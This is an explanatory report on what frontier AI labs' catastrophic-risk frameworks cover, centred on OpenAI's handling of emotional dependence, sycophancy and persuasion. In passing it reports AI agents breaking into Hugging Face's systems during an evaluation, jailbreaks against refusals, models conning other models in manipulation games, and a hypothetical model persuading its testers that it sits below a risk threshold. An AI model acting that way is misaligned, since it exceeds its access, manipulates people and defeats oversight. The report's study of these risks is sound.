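# How frontier AI labs handle societal harms outside their catastrophic-risk frameworks

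## What do catastrophic-risk frameworks cover, and what do they leave out?

Frontier AI labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several publish a policy that makes the release of a new model depend on its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. In this report, "catastrophic-risk framework" refers to any of these five policies.

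The template for these policies came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing "Responsible Scaling Policies". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds several features across labs, including conditions for halting development, tests that do not underestimate the model's abilities, a timetable for those tests, and some internal and external oversight.

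Catastrophic-risk frameworks are deliberately narrow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Chatbots can cause considerable harm well below that threshold. A teenager may come to rely on a chatbot in place of friends, or a chatbot may affirm the delusion of a user in a mental-health crisis that the neighbours are spies. Labs work on such harms, but mostly under other documents and with other tests.

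### From a named risk to a release decision

OpenAI's framework is a useful example because the company wrote out each step. The process starts with a short list of risks from three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. An ability must meet five criteria, including severity, to join the list. For each ability listed, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how the ability could lead to severe harm and who could use it to cause that harm.

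The next part is the capability threshold, which describes in words what a model would have to be able to do before the risk becomes serious. OpenAI uses two levels, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

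OpenAI then tests the model, starting with automated tests. For each one, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order what it calls deep dives, which include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside firms. Testers try to see the model at its most dangerous, so they use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. Someone also has to judge whether a set of results amounts to the ability that the threshold describes.

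OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company intends to release it. OpenAI plans for two ways disaster could happen: a malicious user could exploit the model, or the model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend. The company can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or restricting access to people it trusts. It relies on oversight of the model's actions and limits on what the model can access to guard against misalignment. Staff describe these safeguards in a Safeguards Report, with evidence that each one works and an estimate of the remaining risk.

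In the last step, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model that reaches the threshold stays unreleased until the company finds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, but it would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully grown.

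### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

When OpenAI published the 2025 text, it had no model at the Critical level. In early August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI would step up testing and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

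A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws the software's makers do not yet know about, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the tests that led the company to rate Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and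 used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These expert-led trials bear most directly on the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in real systems and so could not be settled by the ExploitBench score.

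The effects of the finding are a little hard to separate from those of another event in the same weeks. During a cyber evaluation, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which did not include Astra, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the further requirements that the possible Critical rating led to. Any work involving Astra now needed the company's strictest security, and much of it stopped until staff could move it to safer systems. From 7 August, OpenAI also monitored Astra whenever it was used with tools, both inside the company and in training. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly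 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Two days after announcing the Critical finding, OpenAI released Astra to the public as GPT-6 Astra, with added safeguards. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitors that can halt unauthorised actions while customers use the model, and limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Axios led with that limit in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The top rating slowed the launch and attached demanding conditions to it, but did not prevent it.

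The episode also left OpenAI late in updating its framework. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Its guideline was to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a full rewrite.

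OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of its framework by early December 2026, and the categories have not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses the same three. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports ratings of Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after the system card, arranges the company's protections by stage, from research through internal use to public release. The reasons OpenAI gave in August for revising the framework all concerned monitoring, alignment and security. It did not mention adding a category for harms to users or to society.

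### What the five frameworks list

The other labs' frameworks follow much the same logic, but their lists of risks differ. Labs revise these documents often, so each row of the table applies only to the version listed there.

| Lab | Framework and version | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
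| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research and development; high-stakes sabotage by the model |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and development; misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |
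| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, chiefly biological, chemical and cyber; loss of control |

All five labs list chemical and biological weapons, and each has some category for AI that slips human control or speeds up its own development. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. Its list of "Research Categories", abilities it studies but does not yet track, includes no social harms either. The five entries are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

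### The harms left over

Five harms come up again and again in discussions of what these lists omit.

- Emotional dependence is an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot or reliance on it; OpenAI's term is emotional reliance.
- Reinforcement of delusions happens when a chatbot affirms or builds on a user's false and often paranoid or grandiose beliefs.
- Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests.
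- Persuasion, as a risk, means the use of a model to shift people's opinions or actions, for instance in an election; in its large-scale and distorting form, EU rules and some labs call it harmful manipulation.
- Job loss is the loss of work or income when employers use AI to do what people did before.

These harms arise in different ways. Persuasion is most like the risks in the table, because a hostile user can deliberately exploit a model's skill at it. Sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions are tendencies of the model that appear in ordinary conversation, without an attacker. Testing a model's maximum capabilities with its refusals removed would reveal little about either. Emotional dependence develops over weeks or months of using a product. Job loss can occur even when a model behaves well.

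### Where else a lab can put a harm

A harm that has no place in the catastrophic-risk framework can go to several others, and often to more than one.

Some labs also write a compliance framework, a document meant to meet the laws on frontier AI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The EU code includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, so OpenAI's compliance framework covers a risk that the company had dropped from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

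A lab can also cover the harm with a baseline safety evaluation, a routine pre-release test of whether the model's answers break the company's content rules. The lab publishes the results in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI includes emotional reliance as one of six categories in its tests for users under 18. It scores the model in this category on difficult examples drawn from real use and compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The health chapter includes a separate test for mental-health conversations. The Preparedness assessment, with its thresholds, is in a separate, later chapter.

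Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a model, and the lab enforces them by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it pointed to its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of covert influence operations, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. Because the Model Spec covers the model's own conduct, it can address harms such as sycophancy that involve no misuse.

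Some protections are features of the app built around the model. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after long sessions, limits some of the sensitive content they see, and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. A lab can update such features and its models separately.

Finally, a lab can treat a harm as a subject for research. After it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. This research may lead to better tests or product changes, but its findings delay a release only if the company decides they should. Labs tend to address job loss through research or advice to governments. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June lists "workforce and economic transition" under resilience, with AI literacy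 and deepfakes, while the safety heading covers frontier models and young users.

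## On what grounds does a harm stay outside the framework?

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. An ability that fails any one of these criteria is excluded, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI based the criteria partly on ones Meta had published in its own framework. They date from April 2025 and were still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra.

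Emotional dependence is neither a tracked category nor a Research Category in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI states there that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but does not say this about emotional dependence. Readers who want to know why it is left out have to apply the criteria themselves, and OpenAI might apply them differently.

### Emotional dependence against the criteria

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if it can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. Emotional dependence probably meets this criterion. A lonely person might talk to a patient, always-available chatbot most evenings, let a few friendships lapse, and have nobody close by when a crisis comes. Thousands of people would have to go through something like this before it amounted to severe harm in OpenAI's sense, but the criterion requires only that a path exist.

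Measurability is a harder criterion. OpenAI needs tests of a model's abilities whose results closely track the potential for severe harm. The company does test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. But this test grades the model's replies, so it does not measure how attached a person becomes after three months of talking to the model.

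A further difficulty is that capability thresholds assume more ability means more danger. This works well enough for writing exploits, but not for warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to effusively warm. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, so a lab could not set a threshold for warmth and treat everything above it as dangerous.

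OpenAI counts an outcome as net new only if nobody could have brought it about at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. People were already growing attached to companion chatbots such as Replika by then, so the argument that emotional dependence is net new rests on scale. A third of the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI applies the scale condition as written, emotional dependence could meet the criterion.

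Emotional dependence most clearly fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI considers a severe harm to meet this requirement if people feel it at once, or if no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred. Dependence builds up slowly, and it can be remedied if a user stops or a lab retrains the model. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced by about 80% the rate of replies that fell short of its emotional-reliance standards. A suicide is irremediable, but the criterion concerns severe harm as a whole, and a lab that saw deaths accumulating could, at least in principle, act before they reached the thousands.

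### A million people and a cut-off of thousands

OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company's October 2025 estimates show that emotional dependence is hard to fit into this definition.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company did not convert these shares into people, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

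- Heightened attachment: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people
- Suicidal planning or intent: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people
- Possible psychosis or mania: 800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

Some users belong to more than one group, so the combined total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 2.96 million.

The cut-off of "thousands" includes only deaths and grave injuries, so it can't be compared with these much larger totals, which count something else. If a million people skipped dinner with friends to talk to ChatGPT, that alone would not bring the harm any closer to the cut-off.

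If "thousands" means at least 2,000, attachment to ChatGPT would reach the cut-off by causing death or grave injury to one in 600 of the 1.2 million people. For the 560,000 with possible psychosis or mania, the figure would be one in 280. Nobody has measured either rate. A loss of $250 for each of 800 million users would total $200 billion, enough to meet the economic cut-off.

The definition therefore does not exclude scattered harm, since OpenAI never says that the deaths must happen in one event, or even in one year. But OpenAI applies the definition through threat models that each end in a particular kind of disaster, such as an attack with a known pathogen, and testers can check a model for the ability behind it. After an attack that kills 2,000 people, investigators have a date, a place and something to trace back. When 2,000 people die over a year in dozens of countries, each after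 months of conversations and each with their own history, it is very hard to distinguish those deaths from ones that would have happened anyway.

### From a signal to a cause

OpenAI's percentages describe what its systems detected in conversations. They are not estimates of how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

OpenAI will have flagged some people who were fine. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, the test will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases, and its post doesn't include an error rate. OpenAI will also have missed people whose messages showed no signs of a problem.

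Even a correct flag does not show that ChatGPT caused the problem. Some people have psychosis or think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and a company with 800 million users will serve many of them. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to know how often the same signs appear in similar people who do not use it. They would also need to know whether the signs appeared before the person started using ChatGPT, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely or unwell.

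### What the trials found

Randomised trials can separate cause from coincidence, but only for the factors they vary. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three forms of chat (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (anything, a personal prompt or an impersonal one). Questionnaires tracked loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

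The differences between conditions were small. At equal amounts of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended the month a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than open-ended ones did. Across all participants, both loneliness and contact with other people fell slightly. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused those changes, because every participant used it. The researchers suggest that holidays or the season might explain them.

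The study's clearest warning was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. The average was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. But participants largely chose how long to spend, so it is unclear whether heavy use makes people lonely or people who are becoming lonely use the chatbot more.

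Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating dependence because they controlled how warmly the model behaved. Participants who talked to the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, scoring about six points higher on a 100-point scale than those who talked to the colder versions. They also had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better or worse.

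The researchers also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. They estimated one additional such person for every 23 who talked to a warmer model instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters instead of politics. These patterns come from people's ratings over four weeks and are not enough to diagnose dependence, but they suggest that the personality a lab gives a model can make dependence more or less likely.

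Trials published in 2026 found some effects on people's social lives, again mostly small. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group, but did not spend less time with other people. By the end, the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

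Two smaller trials compared a chatbot with an unrelated activity, and neither found that the chatbot made people lonelier. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted a person became less lonely; the chatbot worked no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

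The trial that bears most directly on whether harm is reversible is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group was still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. They also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

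This supports the idea that the harm can be remedied, at least for ordinary users over a few weeks. The evidence is limited because about a quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, and the researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The result also complicates the category of emotional dependence, because a chatbot may leave people slightly lonelier without their becoming attached to it. Most participants used ChatGPT chiefly for practical tasks, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

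None of these trials could provide much evidence about the most severe outcomes. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one such user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental-health problem, but it noted a lack of systematic studies. Researchers therefore have fair evidence about mild effects, which fall below OpenAI's severity cut-off, and very little about severe ones.

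### The argument over narrow frameworks

OpenAI defends its high bar as a way to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the criteria as part of a "sharper focus", and OpenAI says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This approach is sensible because a rule that can stop a launch is demanding to apply. A committee that had to apply it to every way a chatbot can hurt someone might apply it loosely to all harms, including those from pathogens.

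A release gate also needs a test that can assess the harm before release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) cites an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model is in use, and that it is a vaguer and more ambivalent risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The same is true of emotional dependence. A warm manner that draws one user into isolation may help another through a bad week, and a lab testing the model before release cannot know which effect it will have on a particular user.

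Defenders can add that labs have better tools for such harms than a release gate. Because dependence develops through use, a company can learn about it from live conversations and change the model or the app at any time. In October 2025, OpenAI did this by defining the warning signs with clinicians, measuring them in real traffic, retraining the model and measuring again. But OpenAI was grading its own model against its own definitions, and even the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the replies they scored.

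The main objection is that ease of measurement and speed of onset are poor guides to how much a harm matters. For example, few risks are more severe than nuclear weapons, yet OpenAI stopped tracking them in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It also cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. Nuclear risk at least became a Research Category, for which OpenAI promised to develop better threat models and tests. The framework could treat emotional dependence, which is also hard to measure, in the same way.

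A cut-off based on totals also ignores who suffers the harm. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might lower the priority of a risk just as their systems begin to approach it. Both were responding to the decision on persuasion, but their objections apply to any harm that a lab excludes from its framework.

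The requirement of sudden or irreversible harm is easier to defend. A lab must prepare in advance for damage it cannot undo, but it can correct a slow problem after launch. That correction only happens if someone notices the problem and acts on it. Under OpenAI's wording, a slow harm stays out of the framework as long as feasible remedies exist, whether or not anyone uses them.

Commercial pressure may not lead labs to address the harms their frameworks leave out, and a company that follows its users' preferences could make the problem worse. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm model wears off with use, so labs that train on people's immediate reactions will overestimate how much users want that warmth in the long run.

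When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025, he mentioned both the effect of models on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’*. OpenAI's framework has a capability threshold for cybersecurity but not for mental health.

Emotional dependence fits badly into a system of capability thresholds. But a lab could leave it out of that system and still refuse to release a model that did badly on a test for it. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, but it did not name a score that a model would have to reach before release.

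## Why did OpenAI stop scoring persuasion, and what replaced the score?

OpenAI's framework has never covered emotional dependence, but it covered persuasion from December 2023 to April 2025. During that time, the company scored its major new models on how well they could change people's minds, and its rules barred it from releasing any that scored too high. Sam Altman took the risk seriously at the time. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes his prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

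### The 2023 scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI worried about persuasion largely because it usually takes people a lot of effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model can produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore graded a model by the most effective human persuasion it could match.

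| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Release it |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest | Neither release it nor develop it further, except to make it safer |

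These limits applied to the score after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model that scored High without them if refusals or restricted access lowered its score to Medium. It planned to test each model both ways. In a worked example, OpenAI imagined a new model scoring High on persuasion. The company would hold back the release, tighten security so that foreign disinformation groups could not steal the model, and add safeguards until the score fell to Medium. It would also ask for an outside audit, if it could find qualified auditors.

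The framework listed possible tests. Some measured what people did, such as giving to charity, installing a browser extension or typing a password into a fake login page. Another compared a model with a real person, each acting as a long-term online "friend", to see which changed someone's political beliefs more. That test would have come close to measuring emotional dependence and persuasion together, but OpenAI did not report running it for any of the three models discussed below.

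OpenAI admitted its persuasion levels were speculative. It never said how much a "country-wide change agent" shifts opinion, so no test result could show directly that a model had reached the High level.

### How GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 scored

All three models scored Medium, but the tests changed each time.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by measuring changes in opinion. The *GPT-4o System Card* compares the model's articles and chats on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. That put its text marginally into the Medium risk level under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. OpenAI rated every other category Low, so persuasion alone gave GPT-4o its overall Medium rating.

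OpenAI scored the model's voice Low on persuasion. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race listened to a recording or had a conversation in which either the AI or a human tried to persuade them. OpenAI then measured how much their party preferences had changed, and asked again a week later.

| What participants heard | Shift straight away | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
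| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Recording by GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Recording by a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

The AI conversation was about 65% as effective as the human one, and most of the effect of both had gone within a week.

For o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI switched to asking people how persuasive an argument seemed. The main test used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members. People post an opinion there, for example that guests should take their shoes off at the door, and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes how the company turned the forum into a test:

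1. Staff collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies that people had written to them.
2. They asked each model to write its own reply to the same posts.
3. Human evaluators read a post with either a human reply or a model's reply, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5.
4. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply would beat a randomly chosen human one.

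The answer was roughly 80–90% of the time for both o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI treated anything above 95% as clearly superhuman, and concluded that o1 was persuasive at a human level but no better than top human writers.

This is a reasonable test of how good an argument looks to a reader, but not of whether it changes anyone's mind, because the evaluators were judging replies to somebody else's opinion. The result also shows how wide the Medium band was. A model that wins at least four comparisons out of five is well beyond "typical" human writing, but it got the same grade as one that barely matched it.

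OpenAI ran three further tests on o1. In one, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages written for social media. They chose o1's message over GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time when o1 ran without its safeguards. The version with safeguards refused to write the messages. The other two tests were games in which o1 tried to manipulate GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, o1 played a con artist asking for a share of $100. It got some money in 27% of conversations, but only 4% of the total available. In MakeMeSay, o1 had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word, and succeeded about 20% more often than GPT-4o did against a copy of itself.

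OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, still mentions two persuasion tests with human participants. A month later, the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports only two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. GPT-4.5 had the highest success rates yet on both, 57% and 72% respectively. In MakeMePay, one of its tactics was to ask for only two or three dollars, which made GPT-4o more likely to pay but brought in less money overall.

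A model's success at fooling another model is weak evidence that it could persuade voters, and OpenAI seems to have known this. In the same document, it said it was "reconsidering" how to assess persuasion, because the real risk also depends on how people personalise content, spread it and repeat it over time. It added that the influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category less than seven weeks later, although its comments had sounded like a plan for better tests.

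### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI gave two main reasons in the new framework. One was that persuasion risks do not meet its criteria for a tracked category, though it did not say which criterion they fail. The other was that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, OpenAI mentioned its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets technical standards for showing where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California.

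The first reason is hard to reconcile with the 2023 document, in which OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of "many individuals". The 2025 threshold is nearly the same, with "thousands" in place of "many". In 2023, OpenAI thought persuasion could reach that level, and described a Critical model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The 2025 change was to require that a risk also meet the other criteria, including that its harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

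The second reason is stronger, but the examples are narrow. Labels showing where an image came from help against deepfakes but do little when someone knows they are talking to a chatbot and finds its arguments convincing.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels for every category, saying they had played no part in its decisions. This was true of persuasion, which had never reached High in these tests and so had never held up a release on its own. Even if OpenAI had kept the category, a model rated Medium, like GPT-4.5, would have fallen below the lowest remaining threshold. But the public lost a way to follow the trend from one model to the next. The GPT-6.2 system card has no persuasion rating to compare with GPT-4.5's.

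### What OpenAI relies on instead

When OpenAI stopped scoring persuasion in April 2025, it said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The GPT-4.5 system card, which still included the score, had already listed training against political persuasion, monitoring, and investigations of influence operations as safeguards, so OpenAI was keeping existing safeguards rather than replacing the score.

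The version of the Model Spec in force when OpenAI dropped persuasion barred the model from producing content aimed at manipulating the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience. A model should therefore write a stump speech if asked, but refuse to write one designed to manipulate, say, anxious mothers in one Texas suburb. The rule has no threshold, and breaking it does not automatically block a release. OpenAI has since revised the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions line by line in November and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

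Models do not always follow such rules when users try to jailbreak them. In OpenAI's tests on a deliberately difficult set of jailbreaks covering political persuasion, extremism, self-harm and illicit advice, GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers only 51% of the time. OpenAI did not publish a separate figure for political persuasion.

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from using its products for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or discouraging people from voting. The ban is broader than the Model Spec, since it covers a campaign's ordinary leaflets as well as its targeted ones. It also has no threshold, so even a single unpersuasive leaflet breaks the rule. The rule is hard to enforce because a request for a speech about housing looks much the same whether it comes from a candidate or a student.

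The investigations come closest to a measurement. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the covert influence operations it finds and shuts down. The first report graded five operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts and into real communities. None scored above 2, which is useful evidence that a capable model does not guarantee an audience. But the scale only measures the reach of operations that OpenAI has already caught, and a high grade would not oblige the company to do anything about the model. The scale also leaves out open persuasion, such as a political party running a chatbot under its own name.

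### The objections

The most detailed criticism came from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best things about the 2023 framework, partly because other labs left it out, and he objected that OpenAI had not even kept it as a Research Category.

Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem and that a harm people can fix later may not belong in the framework, but disputes that persuasion is that kind of harm. People who have been persuaded of something usually don't want to be talked out of it, so they may resist correction. In the extreme case, a model at the old Critical level could convince its testers that it was below that level. Mowshowitz thinks the problem would start well before that point, and that a company needs to track a risk long before it becomes serious.

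Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. He also wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, took a more neutral view of the change. Krishna told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion either to regulators and society or into its existing rules on how people may use its models. Krishna said it remained to be seen how that would work in politics, where AI's persuasive powers were "still a contested issue". An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service.

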